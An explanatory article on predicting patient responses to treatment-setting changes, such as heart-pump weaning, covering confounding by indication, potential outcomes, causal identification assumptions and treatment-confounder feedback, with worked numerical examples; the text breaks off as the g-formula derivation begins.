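# Predicting how a patient would respond to a change of treatment setting: what-if models and the assumptions behind them

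## What does a "what if we changed the setting?" question ask?

A what-if prediction estimates how a patient's measurements would develop under a stated treatment plan, given everything recorded about that patient so far. Many hospital treatments have adjustable settings, such as the speed of a heart pump, the air pressure and oxygen fraction of a ventilator, or the infusion rate of a drug that raises blood pressure. Staff change these settings many times a day, and before each change they have to judge how the patient would respond. Since the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers have trained models on the records of past patients to estimate these responses, using concepts from statisticians and epidemiologists who had studied treatment effects for decades. This is difficult because the records show only how each patient responded to the settings that staff chose, not how the same patient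 would have responded to other settings.

### A patient on a heart pump

The Impella CP is a small pump on a catheter that sits in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and moves blood from there into the aorta. It has nine support levels, P1 to P9, each with a constant motor speed. Doctors use it during risky procedures on the coronary arteries and for patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts pump too little blood to supply the organs. The key measurement is mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over the heartbeat. *Aortic Pressure Forecasting with Deep Sequence Learning* (2020) cites studies that link more time with MAP below 65 mmHg to organ dysfunction and death.

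A patient is on the pump at P6 with a MAP of 75. The heart seems to be recovering, and the team wants to wean the patient, which means lowering the support step by step until the pump can come out. According to *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the manufacturer's instructions suggest going down two levels at a time and checking for deterioration after each reduction. The clinician decides the rest. The next step would be P4, and the question is what this patient's MAP would be over the next 15 minutes at that level.

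Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Simulator for Mechanical Circulatory Support with Domain Adversarial Neural Process*, built a model for almost exactly this question, trained partly on simulated data. It predicts MAP for the next 15 minutes from a proposed sequence of P-levels and the last 15 minutes of seven signals: MAP, P-level, pump flow, the pressure inside the left ventricle, heart rate, and two measures of how well the heart muscle contracts and relaxes. The pump's console logs its signals 25 times a second, and the researchers averaged them to one value every ten seconds, or 90 values per signal in 15 minutes. Their real data consisted of 43,814 half-hour series from 211 patients. Tumay and colleagues used records from 379 patients, averaging 65.5 hours each, and kept one value every ten minutes.

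A pump's log has frequent entries but covers few variables. It doesn't record surgery or most of what the patient receives through a drip, although both affect blood pressure. Sun and colleagues dropped stretches with medication or intervention alarms for this reason. The hospital's electronic record fills in some of the rest (drugs and doses, laboratory values, notes, age and diagnoses), at irregular times and sometimes hours apart. A what-if prediction needs to know what staff measured or set in each entry, its value, and when. The times separate the history from the plan. At ten o'clock, the patient's history is every measurement up to ten and every past setting, and the level that staff are about to choose is part of the plan.

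### Forecast, what-if prediction and strict counterfactual

A forecast estimates what will happen if care goes on as usual. For example, the 2020 work on aortic pressure predicts MAP from the pump's signals so that the pump can also serve as an early alarm. Usual care includes whatever the staff will do in the meantime. If they normally turn the pump up when the pressure drops, the forecast already includes the effect of that change.

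A what-if prediction replaces usual care with a stated plan, such as P4 for the next 15 minutes. Leaving the pump at P6 is also a plan, and the prediction for it can differ from the forecast under usual care. Suppose that some patients like this one would fall to a pressure of 60 if kept at P6, and that staff would prevent this in most of them by raising the pump to P8. The forecast counts the patients moved to P8 at the pressures they reach there, but the what-if prediction for "hold P6" has to count them at 60. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) plots such predictions on one chart, showing the future lung capacity of a patient with lung disease under no treatment, one dose of one drug, and two doses of another.

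A counterfactual in the strict sense concerns the past. Say the team did go down to P4, and MAP fell to 58. Would MAP have stayed above 65 at P6? The steep fall, which nobody knew about before the change, suggests a weaker heart than the earlier readings had shown, and a weaker heart would probably have done worse at P6 too. The estimate of MAP at P6 may therefore be lower than a model would have predicted before the change.

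The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts these questions into three levels, each with its own notation, which *Simplifying Causality* (2022) quotes. A forecast belongs to the first level, P(y | x), the probability of outcome y given that one observed x. A what-if prediction belongs to the second, P(y | do(x), z), the probability of y when someone intervenes to set x, among cases with feature z. A strict counterfactual belongs to the third, P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) points out that each level needs data or assumptions beyond those of the level below.

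The machine-learning literature uses "counterfactual" for both of the upper two levels, which confuses newcomers. *Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* (2022) has the word in its title, and Lao, Huang and Liu (2026), in *HiSTOR*, describe their method as "longitudinal counterfactual prediction". Both methods, like most models in this field, make what-if predictions, meaning they predict outcomes under a specified sequence of treatments for a patient with a given history. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, prefer "prediction under interventions" because the outcome is still in the future when the prediction is made, so nothing is yet contrary to fact. For example, if the team chooses P4, the prediction for P4 is about something that actually happens.

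### Potential outcomes

The standard notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced it in 1923 for agricultural experiments. Donald Rubin extended it to data from outside experiments in the 1970s, and James Robins to sequences of treatments in 1986. Write Y for the outcome, here MAP 15 minutes from now, and a for a setting. Then Y(a) is the MAP this patient would have under setting a, whether or not anyone chooses it. The patient at P6 has a Y(P6), a Y(P4), and one for every other level. These are the patient's potential outcomes. (Some works write Y with a raised a, or Y[a], and mean the same.)

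A plan with two steps needs two settings, so Y(a1, a2) is the outcome under setting a1 now and a2 at the next step. Y(P5, P4) would be the MAP after a gradual reduction and Y(P4, P4) the MAP after an immediate one. These can differ even though both plans end at P4, because the heart has spent one step at P4 after the gradual reduction and two after the immediate one. The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. Nine levels and three steps give 729 plans, and the 90 ten-second steps in the model of Sun and colleagues allow about 10^86, nearly all of which no clinician would try.

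Each patient lives through one plan and shows one potential outcome. With invented numbers, four patients who share the same recorded history might look like this:

| Patient | MAP if held at P6 | MAP if lowered to P4 | Level the team chose | MAP in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 72 | P6 | 76 |
| B | 74 | 70 | P4 | 70 |
| C | 78 | 61 | P6 | 78 |
| D | 72 | 69 | P4 | 69 |

Only the last two columns exist in any database. Patient C is the one P4 would have harmed, but this harm does not appear in the record because C stayed at P6. Moving C to P4 an hour later would not reveal it either, because C's history would be different by then and the result would apply to that later hour.

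*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the empty cells as missing data and calculates how much uncertainty they leave. Without further assumptions, the records only show that the chance of an outcome under a treatment lies within an interval as wide as the share of people who did not receive that treatment. If a tenth of comparable patients went to P4 and all of them kept a MAP above 65, the chance of staying above 65 at P4 for the whole group could still be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. Three assumptions about how staff chose the settings and what the records captured narrow the interval to a single number.

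### An average over patients with the same history

Since nobody can see two potential outcomes of one person, Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, turn from individual effects to averages over a well-defined population. What-if models do the same with a narrow population, the patients who share a history. Their target is

E[Y(plan) | history]

where E stands for the expected value, or average, and the bar means "among patients with". Read aloud, it is the average MAP that patients with this history would have if all of them followed this plan. *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time* (2024) has the technical name for it in its title.

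In the table the average is 75 at P6 and 68 at P4, so the what-if prediction for P4 would be 68. None of the four patients would have a MAP of 68. The prediction is still correct, because it describes the group, and the recorded history cannot distinguish the patients within it. Patients with identical records still differ in unrecorded ways, such as the state of the heart muscle or a drug that the pump's log does not list, and chance events after ten o'clock will add to these differences. Luijken and colleagues therefore call such predictions "individualized" rather than individual.

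A longer and richer history narrows the group and makes the average more informative about each member. In a fully understood, deterministic system the average would equal the individual outcome, but Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, regard such cases as very special and atypical. Seven signals with 90 values each make 630 numbers, and in practice no two patients match on all of them, so a model has to estimate the average from patients with similar histories.

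An average can also hide the risk that a patient's blood pressure will fall too low. A predicted average MAP of 68 is reassuring if every patient ends up between 66 and 70, but much less so if one in four drops to 61, as in the table. Some models therefore estimate the whole distribution of Y(plan) given the history, which also gives the chance that MAP falls below 65. *G-Transformer* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines both the average and the distribution as targets. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) starts from the distribution and takes its mean when a single number is enough.

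Dawid and Senn argue that the strict counterfactual adds nothing to the clinician's decision, even though it concerns this very patient. In their example, 49 percent of patients with certain characteristics recover if treated and 21 percent if untreated. The treatment might rescue 28 patients in a hundred and harm none, or it might rescue 49 and harm 21 who would have recovered without it. Both possibilities produce the same two recovery rates, so even unlimited data from an experiment comparing treated and untreated patients could not show which is true. Watching one patient recover also does not settle whether the treatment was the reason. Under either possibility, treating everyone gives the most recoveries, 49 in a hundred.

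Dawid and Senn argued against Pearl and Scott Mueller, who hold that a good policy should weigh the probability of harm to the individual and who combine experimental with non-experimental data to bound that probability. Mueller and Pearl's strongest case is an example in which only the counterfactual analysis seems to detect a harmful treatment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that the comparison was uneven, because only the counterfactual analysis had used the non-experimental data. When both analyses use it, under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, they always agree on whether a treatment harms. The what-if prediction is therefore the right one for someone choosing between P6 and P4, while the strict counterfactual remains useful for questions of blame and explanation afterwards.

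### Fixed plans and reactive rules

"Turn it down to P4" could mean keeping the pump at P4 for the full 15 minutes whatever happens. It could also mean switching to P4 now and giving usual care from then on, with staff free to turn the pump back up, or keeping it at P4 unless MAP drops below 65, and then returning to P6 immediately. Luijken and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for women in labour, where "vaginal delivery" may exclude a caesarean section throughout, leave it open as in usual care, or require one once the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal. Each version has its own risk of a bad outcome, so a model that predicts the risk under one version will mislead a doctor who has another in mind.

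A fixed plan, or static strategy, is a list of settings drawn up in advance. A reactive rule, or dynamic strategy, ties each setting to the patient's state at that time, as in "lower the level by one every five minutes if MAP stays above 65". Xiong and colleagues define a dynamic strategy g as a set of functions, one per time step, each of which turns the history so far into a setting. The outcome under the rule is Y(g), and the target becomes E[Y(g) | history].

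Two patients can follow the same five-minute rule and end up at different levels. One whose MAP holds goes from P6 to P5, P4 and P3, while another whose MAP drops to 63 after the first step stays at P5. To predict the outcome under this rule, a model has to estimate the MAP at five minutes to determine the next level, then do the same at each later step. Under a fixed plan, it is given all the levels from the start. Xiong and colleagues note that most earlier deep-learning models handled only fixed plans.

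Clinicians mostly work by rules, even unwritten ones, and few would hold P4 for hours while the pressure fell. The difference between a fixed plan and a rule shrinks over a short enough horizon. Luijken and colleagues suggest keeping a plan fixed only until the next decision, then predicting again with the new measurements. Sun and colleagues chose a 15-minute window on physicians' advice, and it suits a fixed plan of this kind. Tumay and colleagues simulate six hours of weaning. Their model takes one P-level at a time and returns the patient's next state, so a rule can choose each level based on the state before it.

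## Why can an accurate forecast give the wrong answer about a change of setting?

Clinicians choose a pump level based partly on how the patient is doing, so the recorded level also carries information about the patient. A model can use that information to forecast more accurately, but the same information distorts its prediction of what would happen at a different level.

### A thousand patients and two settings

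Suppose that 1,000 patients are on a heart pump with only a low and a high setting, and that half of them are stable and half unstable. A stable patient has a MAP of 80 at the low setting and 85 at the high one, and an unstable patient has 55 and 60. The high setting therefore raises everyone's pressure by 5 mmHg. Clinicians give it to 80 percent of the unstable patients, who need more help, and to 20 percent of the stable ones. The records then look like this:

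| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 400 patients, MAP 80 | 100 patients, MAP 85 |
| Unstable | 100 patients, MAP 55 | 400 patients, MAP 60 |
| Everyone | 500 patients, mean MAP 75 | 500 patients, mean MAP 65 |

The mean is (100 × 85 + 400 × 60) / 500 = 65 mmHg at the high setting and (400 × 80 + 100 × 55) / 500 = 75 mmHg at the low one. The high setting looks 10 mmHg worse, although it helps every patient by adding 5 mmHg. This is because 80 percent of the patients at the high setting are unstable, against 20 percent at the low one, and instability lowers the value by 25 mmHg. The difference in patients lowers the high setting's mean by 0.6 × 25 = 15 mmHg, so the overall difference is 5 − 15 = −10 mmHg.

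Stability is a confounder here, meaning it influences both the choice of setting and the outcome. Doctors call this pattern confounding by indication. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, describe it in intensive care, where a beneficial treatment can look harmful because the sickest patients get it. The same problem can arise with heart pumps. The data of Tumay and colleagues contain few unstable patients at low pump levels, which corresponds to the cell with 100 patients in the table.

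If the records show who was stable, we can first compare the settings within each group. Mean MAP is 5 mmHg higher with the high setting in both stable and unstable patients. Weighting the groups by their share of all 1,000 patients gives a mean MAP of 72.5 mmHg if everyone had the high setting and 67.5 mmHg if everyone had the low one. This adjustment is enough for a single decision. Over several decisions, an earlier setting can change the patient's stability, which then guides the next setting (treatment-confounder feedback), so the averaging has to be done step by step with the g-formula.

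### Why training favours the wrong answer

Now suppose the records don't show stability. Developers usually train a forecasting model to minimize its average squared error, and the forecasts that do this are the averages in the records, 65 for a patient at the high setting and 75 for one at the low setting. A second model ignores the setting and forecasts 70 for everybody. A third has the true average effect and forecasts 72.5 at the high setting and 67.5 at the low one. The last column below shows all three models' errors in a hospital with the same kinds of patients where a coin toss decides the setting.

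| Forecast at high / low | Mean squared error, clinicians choose | Mean squared error, coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 65 / 75 (pattern in the records) | 100 | 213 |
| 70 / 70 (setting ignored) | 125 | 163 |
| 72.5 / 67.5 (true average effect) | 156 | 156 |

When clinicians choose the setting, the model that gets the sign of the effect wrong forecasts most accurately, and the model with the right effect is the least accurate. This is not a training failure, because a patient at the high setting really is likely to have a lower pressure, and the forecast should reflect that. The error occurs when someone takes a patient at the low setting, changes the input to "high", and treats the difference of −10 between the two forecasts as the effect of turning the pump up.

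More data of the same kind would only make the 65 and the 75 more exact. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, derive this for shop prices, where retailers may discount more deeply when they expect strong demand. In their simple linear model, a forecaster learns the slope β − δ·Var(ξ)/Var(log p), where β is the true effect of price p on sales, ξ is the demand that the retailer anticipates but the data omit, and δ is how strongly the retailer responds to it. This slope doesn't depend on the sample size. In their simulated markets, extra data generally improved the forecasts, but the error in the predicted effect of a price change stayed flat or grew, except for a method that used outside information about prices.

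Hong and colleagues also tested models on real sales of crackers and breakfast cereals. Nobody knows the true effect of price on these sales, but they should fall after a 10 percent price increase. The most accurate forecasting model in each category predicted unchanged or higher sales in about one in six cases. Double machine learning, an econometric method that isolates price changes unrelated to demand, forecast less accurately but got the direction right every time.

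A clinical model's inputs include much more than the setting. If the last 15 minutes of MAP readings show that a patient is unstable, the model can separate the two groups much as the table does, and the distortion shrinks. The remaining distortion comes from whatever the history doesn't show. Bai (2026) proves a general version of this in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*. For the best possible forecaster trained on ordinary records, the difference between two forecasts equals the true effect plus a confounding term, which vanishes if the forecaster's inputs account for every common cause of setting and outcome.

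Including past values of the confounder may not be enough to prevent this error. Bai simulated series in which a third variable drives both the setting and the outcome. A forecaster given that variable's past values still has to estimate its next value, and it bases the estimate partly on the proposed setting. On the heart pump, if staff usually chose P8 when they saw a patient getting worse, entering P8 for the next 15 minutes would lower the forecast, even though the P8 is only hypothetical here.

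Bai then put what-if questions to four general-purpose forecasting models. Each model answered once after seeing a past in which the hidden variable influenced the setting, and once after a past with randomized settings. The true effect was 1 in both cases. On average, the answers after the confounded past were 0.57 to 0.95 higher than those after the randomized past, depending on the model. Giving the models the confounder's past and future values should close this gap, and for an ordinary regression it does. For Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon, the gap was only about 40 percent smaller than with past values alone, and for TiRex-2 it didn't shrink at all. A forecaster may therefore fail to use the confounder properly even when the record contains it.

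### Repeating the last value

A model can also have low average error when it has learned almost nothing about the setting. Patients on a pump often stay at one level with a steady pressure for long periods, so forecasters compare their models with persistence, the rule that the future value equals the last one measured. Persistence can score very well even though it predicts no change whatever the setting.

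Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, give an extreme case from a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, where a physician fills in a daily form on infections and organ function. Only 3.81 percent of the entries they scored differed from the day before. Copying yesterday's form was therefore 96.2 percent accurate while missing every change. A neural network that got about a fifth of the changed entries right reached only 93.4 percent, because it also altered 3.7 percent of the entries that had stayed the same. After extra training on these forms, one pretrained forecaster differed from plain copying on 2 of 281,952 entries. (The physicians could see their previous answers, which may have made the forms more repetitive than the patients.)

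Blood pressure varies more than the entries on a form, but most of the pump data are also steady. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Aortic Pressure Forecasting with Deep Learning*, collected about 520,000 ten-minute sequences, and the pressure swung by 10 mmHg or more in only about one in five. They tested on equal shares of rising, falling and steady sequences, which is fairer, and reported an error of 1.8 mmHg over five minutes. About 65 percent of Sun and colleagues' data was steady. Neither paper lists persistence among its comparison models, so the published errors don't show how much the models improve on repeating the last reading.

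Sun and colleagues reported error separately for steady, rising and falling pressure, and the ranking of their models changed with the trend. One variant had the lowest average error, 5.57 mmHg, against 6.65 for the version they chose. It was more accurate when pressure was steady (4.23 against 5.36) but less accurate when pressure was rising (8.19 against 6.94) or falling (9.74 against 8.46). They preferred the other version because clinicians need the model most when pressure is changing. In one of their examples, staff lowered the pump from P7 to P5 and mean arterial pressure dropped. Two rival models predicted a flat line, although one of them had an average error only 0.3 mmHg higher than the chosen model's.

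Scoring the changes separately reveals flat forecasts but not confounding, because the test still uses the levels physicians chose. A model that had learned the −10 from the thousand patients would do well on such a test.

Comparisons with persistence can also differ between hospital databases. Li and colleagues forecast whether vital signs such as heart rate would cross a threshold. On the database used for training, their model beat persistence, which uses the patient's last measured value as the forecast, in 11 of 12 settings. On a second database, it was better in 1 of 9 settings and worse in 2.

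### Separating out respiratory support

In *Learning Response-Aware Patient Dynamics for Respiratory Support*, Lu and Nemati (2026) tried to make the role of treatment visible inside the model. Their patients were adults in intensive care who were breathing room air, ordinary oxygen, high-flow oxygen through the nose, or pressurized air from a non-invasive ventilator. The model uses six hours of history to predict 50 measurements for each of the next six hours, given the support the patient actually received. Lu and Nemati trained it on 6,762 patients from one institution, tuned it on another 1,912 from the same institution, and tested it on 564 patients from a later period and 791 from a second institution.

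The model predicts the change from one hour to the next as the sum of a baseline part, which depends only on the patient's state, and a support-related part, which depends on the state and the current support. Without a further rule this split is arbitrary, because moving any amount from one part to the other gives the same forecast. Lu and Nemati use room air as the reference and penalize the model in training when it assigns change to the support-related part during room-air hours. They prove that only one split is possible if this part is exactly zero on room air. The baseline is then the average change among patients in a given state on room air, and the support-related part is the average change among patients in the same state on the current support, minus the baseline.

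This is the same comparison of averages as in the example of the thousand patients. If the low setting were the reference and the patient's state left out stability, the baseline would be a MAP of 75 and the setting-related part would be −10. This split would be unique, but the −10 would still have the wrong sign if read as a treatment effect.

Lu and Nemati built the model up in stages and measured the mean squared error at each stage, with every variable scaled by its standard deviation:

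| Model | Tuning patients, first institution | Later period, first institution | Second institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline part only | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.778 |
| With support-related part | 0.268 | 0.304 | 0.814 |
| Also feeding the predicted change back into the patient's state | 0.266 | 0.302 | 0.775 |

The support-related part alone gained 0.002 on the patients used for tuning and nothing in the later period, and it lost 0.036 at the second institution. One likely reason for the small gain is that the patient's state already includes the previous six hours of support, so the current setting adds little when the support has not changed.

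The loss at the second institution would be expected if the model had learned the first institution's habits. In the thousand patients, the pattern from the records predicted better than the model that ignored the setting while the same clinicians were choosing the setting, and worse when a coin toss decided it. The study can't confirm this explanation. Even the baseline-only model had almost three times the error at the second institution, so the patients or the measurements must have differed in other ways, and the table has no error bars.

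Lu and Nemati compared their model with persistence. The full model's root mean squared error was about 6 percent lower at the first institution, in both groups of patients, and 2 percent lower at the second. On measurements that had moved by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, it was about 10 percent lower at the first institution and 4 percent lower at the second, so the model forecasts some changes. Lu and Nemati decline to interpret the support-related part as a treatment effect, because clinicians chose the support, possibly for reasons missing from the data, and because the model doesn't separate out other treatments given at the same time. They leave what-if questions to future work.

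### Adding doses to a patient's record

In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) use a forecasting model to choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They turned the records of 36,930 intensive care patients from eight hospitals into sequences of events, such as a heart rate in a certain range or a dose of a drug. They trained a model to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. To try out a treatment, they insert the drug into the sequence and have the model generate the next 24 hours of events. A second model uses these events to estimate the patient's risk of death.

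Before using this to plan treatment, they checked whether the model responds to dose. They took patients with severe organ failure, added between 1 and 20 entries for one type of drug, and recorded the predicted mortality. Some of the results:

| Drug entries added | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
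| Antibiotics | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Pickard and colleagues describe the steroid response as a consistent, monotonic decrease, but the prediction rises from 0.33 at two entries to 0.41 at four and falls steadily only after about eight. The vasopressor response rises and then falls, and the antibiotic response has no trend. They conclude that the model's response differs by drug and count this as support for using it to plan treatment.

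The test can't separate the effect of a drug from the severity of the illness. Doctors give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low, and more of them as the patient gets worse, so a long run of vasopressor entries is a sign of a very sick patient. A model that had learned only this would also predict rising mortality up to ten entries, whatever the drug does. The fall in predicted mortality with more steroid entries fits the evidence from randomized trials, which Pickard and colleagues cite, that steroids probably reduce deaths in sepsis. But a patient has to stay alive to receive a twentieth dose, so predicted mortality could also fall because a long run of steroid entries marks the survivors.

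Telling them apart requires knowing the true effect of dose on mortality in such patients, which the test does not provide. Pickard and colleagues acknowledge that treatment indication confounds their training data and that the model's predictions may be unreliable for treatments that are rare in those data.

The distinction matters more for the planner than for a forecast shown on a screen, because the planner picks the option with the best predicted outcome. If the rise in the vasopressor row comes from how sick the patients were, a planner that minimizes predicted mortality would withhold the drug from patients who need it.

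## What must be true for patient records to contain the answer?

Comparing stable patients with stable patients and unstable with unstable gave the right answer for the thousand patients because their invented hospital met three assumptions. "High" meant the same treatment for everyone (consistency), the clinicians' choice depended on nothing relevant to blood pressure except stability (no unmeasured confounding), and both groups contained patients at each setting (positivity).

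If all three assumptions hold, Hernán and Robins explain, an analyst can treat the records as an experiment in which chance chose each patient's setting, with odds that depended only on recorded facts. An ideal experiment guarantees these assumptions by design, but an analyst using ordinary records has to assume they hold, and Hernán and Robins call them "often heroic".

When a plan has several steps, the assumptions must hold at every step. Garriga, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) state them in *ORTHOGEN* in the form that recent what-if models use. Here, A is the setting that staff chose at some step, and H is the patient's history up to that choice. As before, Y is the recorded outcome and Y(plan) is the potential outcome.

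### Consistency

If a patient received setting a (A = a), the recorded outcome Y equals Y(a), the outcome that patient would have under a. For a plan, Y equals Y(plan) if the patient's settings matched the plan at every step.

Consistency means that the outcome recorded for a patient who received treatment a is that patient's Y(a), the outcome they would have under a. This requires the label a to stand for one definite treatment, the same in the records as in the question. Suppose the console of an Impella heart pump logs the setting P4, the motor runs at the speed for P4, the pump is correctly positioned, and staff change nothing else for 15 minutes. The patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) at the end is then their Y(P4).

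Motor speed is constant at P4, but flow also depends on the pressure difference between the ventricle and the aorta, so two patients at P4 can get different amounts of blood from the pump. This isn't a problem by itself, because the pressure difference is part of the patient's state and the flow is part of the response to P4. It is a problem if the flow drops because the catheter has slipped. If P4 gives a MAP of 70 with the pump in place and 62 with a slipped pump, and a fifth of the P4 records come from slipped pumps, the average MAP in the records is 68.4. A clinician who has just confirmed on ultrasound that the pump is in place should expect 70, and a hospital where only one pump in twenty slips should expect an average of 69.6.

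The value that staff set can also differ from what the patient gets. An oxygen mask set to 60 percent delivers less if it fits loosely, because the patient draws in room air around the edges. Clinicians can still use records of the set value to predict what would happen if they set the mask to 60 percent, provided masks fit as loosely in future as they did in the past, but not what would happen if the patient actually breathed 60 percent oxygen.

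Staff sometimes change a drug at the same time as the pump level. Suppose that lowering the pump to P4 would by itself bring a patient's MAP down to 66 mmHg, but staff usually also raise the dose of a vasopressor, which adds 6 mmHg. The records then show a MAP of 72 at P4. That is correct for P4 with more vasopressor, but a clinician who lowers the pump and leaves the drug alone will see 66. If the data include the dose, a model can treat pump level and dose together as one setting. The pump's own log omits most drugs, so a model trained on it alone can't do this.

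### No unmeasured confounding

The formal statement is A ⟂ Y(plan) | H, where ⟂ means "is unrelated to". Among patients with the same recorded history H, the chosen setting A is unrelated to Y(plan), the outcome they would have under the plan. For example, if all of these patients had gone to P4, those who actually did and those who actually stayed at P6 would have had the same MAP on average. The statement concerns potential outcomes, so the setting may still be related to the recorded MAP, as we would expect if changing the setting affects MAP.

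The four patients with identical histories, two of whom went to P4, illustrate the effect of a violation. Patient C stayed at P6, but C's MAP would have dropped to 61 at P4. If the team kept C at P6 because a nurse noticed cold hands, the choice depended on something missing from the history. The two patients who went to P4 had an average MAP of 69.5, while the average for all four at P4 would have been 68. A larger sample would even out this gap if C had stayed at P6 by chance, but not if the nurse's observation was the reason.

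In *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, a review of models for disease courses, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) expect the assumption to hold when clinicians decide entirely from well-documented information such as vital signs, laboratory values and earlier responses to treatment. They expect it to fail when clinicians act on an informal impression of frailty, unrecorded family wishes or an unspoken sense of how ill someone is. A ward with a written weaning protocol, where the only other influence on decisions is how busy the staff are, would come close to meeting the assumption.

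A factor can influence the choice of treatment and still be safe to leave out of the analysis. Hernán and Robins give the example of tissue type, which affects who receives a donor heart but does not predict death once the analysis accounts for the patient's condition and whether the patient had a transplant. Cold hands matter because they also help predict how the pressure will change.

No amount of data can confirm that the records include every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. Hernán and Robins show this with an invented table of 20 patients, some of whom received a heart transplant. If the recorded severity of illness accounts for all the differences between the groups, the transplant has no effect on the risk of death. If the transplanted patients also had more of some unrecorded risk factor, the same table means that transplants lower the risk of death. If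 the other patients had more of it, the table means that transplants raise the risk.

A longer history usually makes the assumption more plausible, but Hernán and Robins warn against adjusting for everything available. Some variables, such as which physician is on duty, affect only the choice of setting. If the records lack a confounder, adjusting for the physician can increase the error that the missing confounder causes. Analysts can't identify such variables from the data, so they have to rely on medical knowledge.

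The patient's past settings must also be recorded correctly. When an earlier setting confounds the effect of a later one, random errors in recording it can make an ineffective treatment seem to have an effect, or exaggerate the effect of one that works.

### Positivity

Positivity requires P(A = a | H) > 0 for every history that can occur, meaning that the setting must have had some chance of being chosen whatever the patient's state. At a MAP of 75 with a recovering heart, some clinicians would lower the pump to P4 and others would wait until the morning, so the records contain both choices. If a ward's protocol raises the pump level whenever MAP drops below 60, the records contain no patients at 55 who were left at a low level, and no evidence of what would have happened to such patients. Feng and colleagues give the example of a rule that a creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function)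 above 3.0 always triggers dialysis.

Answering a question about one plan requires positivity only for that plan, in the states patients reach while following it. The same records may therefore be enough to answer a question about one plan but not another.

Making one of the last two assumptions more plausible tends to make the other less plausible. Using a more detailed history makes hidden reasons for a choice less likely, but it also divides the patients into smaller groups, and in a small enough group everybody has the same setting.

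### When one setting influences the next

With two or more decisions, comparing like with like can fail even if all three assumptions hold, because of treatment-confounder feedback. Feng and colleagues describe this in the treatment of low blood pressure. When fluid from a drip raises a patient's blood pressure, doctors become less likely to start a vasopressor. Blood pressure is therefore both an effect of the fluid and a confounder for the vasopressor.

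The modern treatment of this problem goes back to Robins (1986), *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, which dealt with workplace exposures. Workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure to whatever the factory uses, so the people with the longest exposure are those who stayed healthy enough to keep working. Earlier exposure may affect employment status, which in turn predicts death and determines further exposure. Robins showed that the usual analyses can therefore underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for employment status. When he reanalysed the deaths of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, he found increased mortality, overall and from lung cancer, that the standard methods had missed.

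A pump example with two decisions makes the problem concrete. A thousand patients start on a pump, and a coin toss sets it to high or low. An hour later a patient is stable with probability 0.8 after the high setting and 0.4 after the low one. Clinicians then choose the second setting, and they choose high for 25 percent of the stable patients and 75 percent of the unstable ones. The final MAP depends on stability and on the second setting, and the records look like this:

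| First setting | State after an hour | Second setting high | Second setting low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Stable (400) | 100 patients, MAP 80 | 300 patients, MAP 75 |
| High | Unstable (100) | 75 patients, MAP 60 | 25 patients, MAP 55 |
| Low | Stable (200) | 50 patients, MAP 80 | 150 patients, MAP 75 |
| Low | Unstable (300) | 225 patients, MAP 60 | 75 patients, MAP 55 |

Comparing the patients who followed each plan underestimates how much higher MAP would be if everyone had high-high instead of low-low. The 175 patients with high-high have a mean MAP of (100 × 80 + 75 × 60) / 175 = 71.4, and the 225 with low-low have a mean of (150 × 75 + 75 × 55) / 225 = 68.3, a difference of about 3 mmHg. The reason for the underestimate is the same as in the earlier example: unstable patients make up 43 percent of the high-high group, although only 20 percent of patients are unstable after a high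 start. In the low-low group, unstable patients are underrepresented.

Garriga and colleagues point out that matching patients on their history at the moment of prediction doesn't solve this problem. Two patients with identical records at ten o'clock can differ at eleven, when staff make the next choice.

Comparing within the groups, as with the single decision, also gives the wrong answer. Among stable patients, high-high gives 80 mmHg and low-low gives 75. Among unstable patients, the figures are 60 and 55. The difference is 5 mmHg in both groups, but holding stability fixed leaves out most of the benefit of a high first setting, which comes from making more patients stable.

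*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives another reason not to hold such a confounder fixed, because doing so can create an association between treatment and outcome where there is no effect. Hernán and Robins work through an example with 32,000 invented HIV patients and two rounds of a treatment that has no effect on anyone's final health. The treatment does raise the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, which doctors use to decide on the second round. Patients treated twice end up 13.3 points worse on a health score than those never treated, and still 8 points worse when compared within each level of the CD4 count.

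The 8 points come from immune damage that nobody recorded. A patient whose count is low despite treatment probably has severe damage, while an untreated patient with the same count may have much less, so comparing the two also compares different degrees of damage. The three assumptions still hold, because the damage affects the second treatment only through the count, which is in the records. The data are sufficient in this case, and the error comes from the method of adjustment.

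### The g-formula, line by line

Robins's solution was to average over the confounder as it would develop under the plan. Below, L is the patient's state between the two settings. The quantity to estimate is E[Y(a1, a2)], averaged here over all patients. Each line rewrites the one before it.

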